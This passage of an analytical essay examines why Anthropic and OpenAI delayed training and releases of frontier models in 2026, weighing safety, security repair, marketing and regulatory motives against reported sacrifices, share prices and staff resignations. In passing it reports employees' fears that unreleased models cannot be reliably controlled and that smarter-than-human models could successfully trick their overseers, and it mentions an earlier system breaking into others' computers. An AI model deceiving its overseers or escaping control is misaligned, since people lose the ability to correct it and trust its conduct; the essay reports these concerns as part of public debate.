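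| Anthropic: general release of some new models | Until classifiers improve | Weak misuse classifiers | Sales of earlier models | Unknown | No |
| Anthropic: full internal use of one model | Unknown | Need for more testing and monitoring | Limited use by staff | Unknown | No |

### What the companies did meanwhile

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for slower development. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later, although Altman had endorsed the call. Anthropic followed with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Dianne Penn, who manages products for Anthropic's research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing," according to Freedom Bunker.

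Penn has a point, because an industry that had agreed to go slowly would still release models. But each launch pays for more training and puts pressure on rivals to respond. Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that staying at the frontier required a continuous, overlapping release schedule. Customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown in the autumn of 2026.

The six-week delay is also small compared with Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If all of Anthropic's work stopped for six weeks of a year, the other 46 weeks at double speed would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks did at the old rate. At 1.3 times the old speed, they would bring about 60 weeks' worth. Only one pretraining run is waiting, so the actual loss is smaller, and Anthropic is still moving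 faster than it was a year ago.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Eadicicco's CNN report says the company's value reached $2 trillion that day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion. The listing makes a pause easier to afford, but it also adds shareholders who expect growth. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September that it wouldn't go public this year while it continued its safety work. The delay may be another sacrifice, though companies postpone listings for many reasons.

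Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay, but this doesn't prove that the delay cost the company nothing. Index funds were buying that day, and the price probably already reflected what the prospectus had disclosed. A longer and less voluntary halt might have a very different effect. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, on the forum LessWrong, imagines Anthropic's own rules forcing it to stop because its arguments for a model's safety have failed. In this scenario, the company loses perhaps $2 billion of its value a day and tries the cheapest fixes before it stops any training. Six weeks at that rate would come to $84 billion, slightly more than the listing raised. Nobody has tested whether Anthropic would accept a loss of that size.

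The White House Accord on Super Intelligence didn't require anyone to hold back. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes the companies as promising to "self-police". Auditors could make later pauses easier to verify. But the companies gave up very little by signing, and signing isn't evidence that any of them would delay a model.

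### Warnings and resignations

Six days before Amodei's second essay, Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* in Axios. More than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions told her that the two companies had unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale and hadn't found reliable ways to control them. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

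These sources are anonymous, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. A rumour that a company's secret model is too powerful to release can also make the company look good. But some of the same employees reportedly fear that executives will put profit before safety, which doesn't help the company's image. The reports support the companies' claim that they are holding models back, and suggest that some staff don't think this is enough.

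Developers still use the models they withhold. An Anthropic mathematician reportedly used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow later releases, according to Business Today. Such requirements might protect the public from misuse but still let the company use its strongest models for research.

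Some employees have gone further and left. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he gave up shares he would have received by staying. On the day of Anthropic's market debut, he spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and that some accuse it of pushing the industry closer to such self-improvement. A few days before the debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

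Someone who gives up a well-paid job is easier to believe than a company whose shares rise when it announces a delay. But a resignation doesn't show that the company's concern is fake, since Coxon and Amodei could both be sincere and still disagree about how much restraint the danger requires. Resignations also change who is left to argue for caution inside the company.

### Restraint, repair, marketing or regulatory strategy

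People say companies delayed in these cases because they sincerely wanted to reduce the danger, needed to repair their security, wanted publicity, or hoped to shape the law in their favour. A company can have several of these motives at once.

The need for repairs explains OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's summer halt quite well, since almost any company whose software had broken into other people's computers would stop to fix it. It also explains part of the November delay. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and in the prospectus it gave protecting its weights as the only reason to wait. A company with no interest in safety would still want to protect its most valuable asset from theft. In the essay, Amodei added better alignment as a second reason, and it matters whether this was part of the decision from the start. The two aims overlap, however, since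 a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards.

GPT-6.1 Astra and the four-month wait for Mythos are harder to explain as mere repair. The companies could have sold these models, and the reported problem was the harm the models might do to other people. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity could have led to the same decisions, but companies face those risks because the danger is real.

Tech Trenches argues that the warnings were marketing because every one in 2026 came close to a launch or a financing event. The frequency of such events makes this argument less persuasive. Anthropic launched models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. No day between the two essays was more than 17 days from one of these events, so a warning on almost any date would have looked suspicious. Publicity doesn't settle whether the warnings were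 marketing either, because Amodei's race to the top works only if other companies hear about Anthropic's example.

A critic quoted by Freedom Bunker accused Anthropic of missing its pretraining schedule and presenting the delay as moral restraint. If so, Anthropic misled investors when it wrote in the prospectus that it had chosen to delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next weeks on their later training. The prospectus doesn't rule this out, and if it's true, Anthropic sacrificed much less by delaying. Another commenter replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if the company used the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead.

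The regulatory explanation predates the delays. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company wanted rules to protect it from competitors. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, writing that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern. He based this on years of experience with corporate spin, which gives his judgment some weight, but others can't check it.

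A leaked draft bill makes Sacks's theory less convincing but raises the worry that Anthropic wanted light rules for itself. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had been promoting the draft in Congress before Politico revealed it on 16 October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. A company that wanted to burden its rivals with rules would have asked for much more. The draft was also far weaker than what Amodei publicly requested six weeks later.

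Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried but still calls its mission hypocritical, because a safety-minded company that builds advanced AI makes it seem acceptable for anybody to do so. If he is right, even a sincere six-week delay could do harm by making the rest of the work look more responsible than it is.

Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. The cases so far fit that description for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies have given up weeks or months of sales, but neither has yet accepted a delay long enough to seriously risk its place among the leaders.

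Several facts could show which explanation best fits the November delay. Anthropic gave up little if its chips trained other frontier models between November and January, and more if they ran safety experiments. It would also help to know whether Anthropic, before deciding to wait, wrote down the security and alignment standard that the next model must meet, and whether it will wait longer if the model falls short. Another useful fact would be whether the reassigned staff are still working on safety in a year. METR, SecureBio and Accenture, which now have evaluators inside Anthropic, could find out. They may not be free to tell the public, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from its November report.
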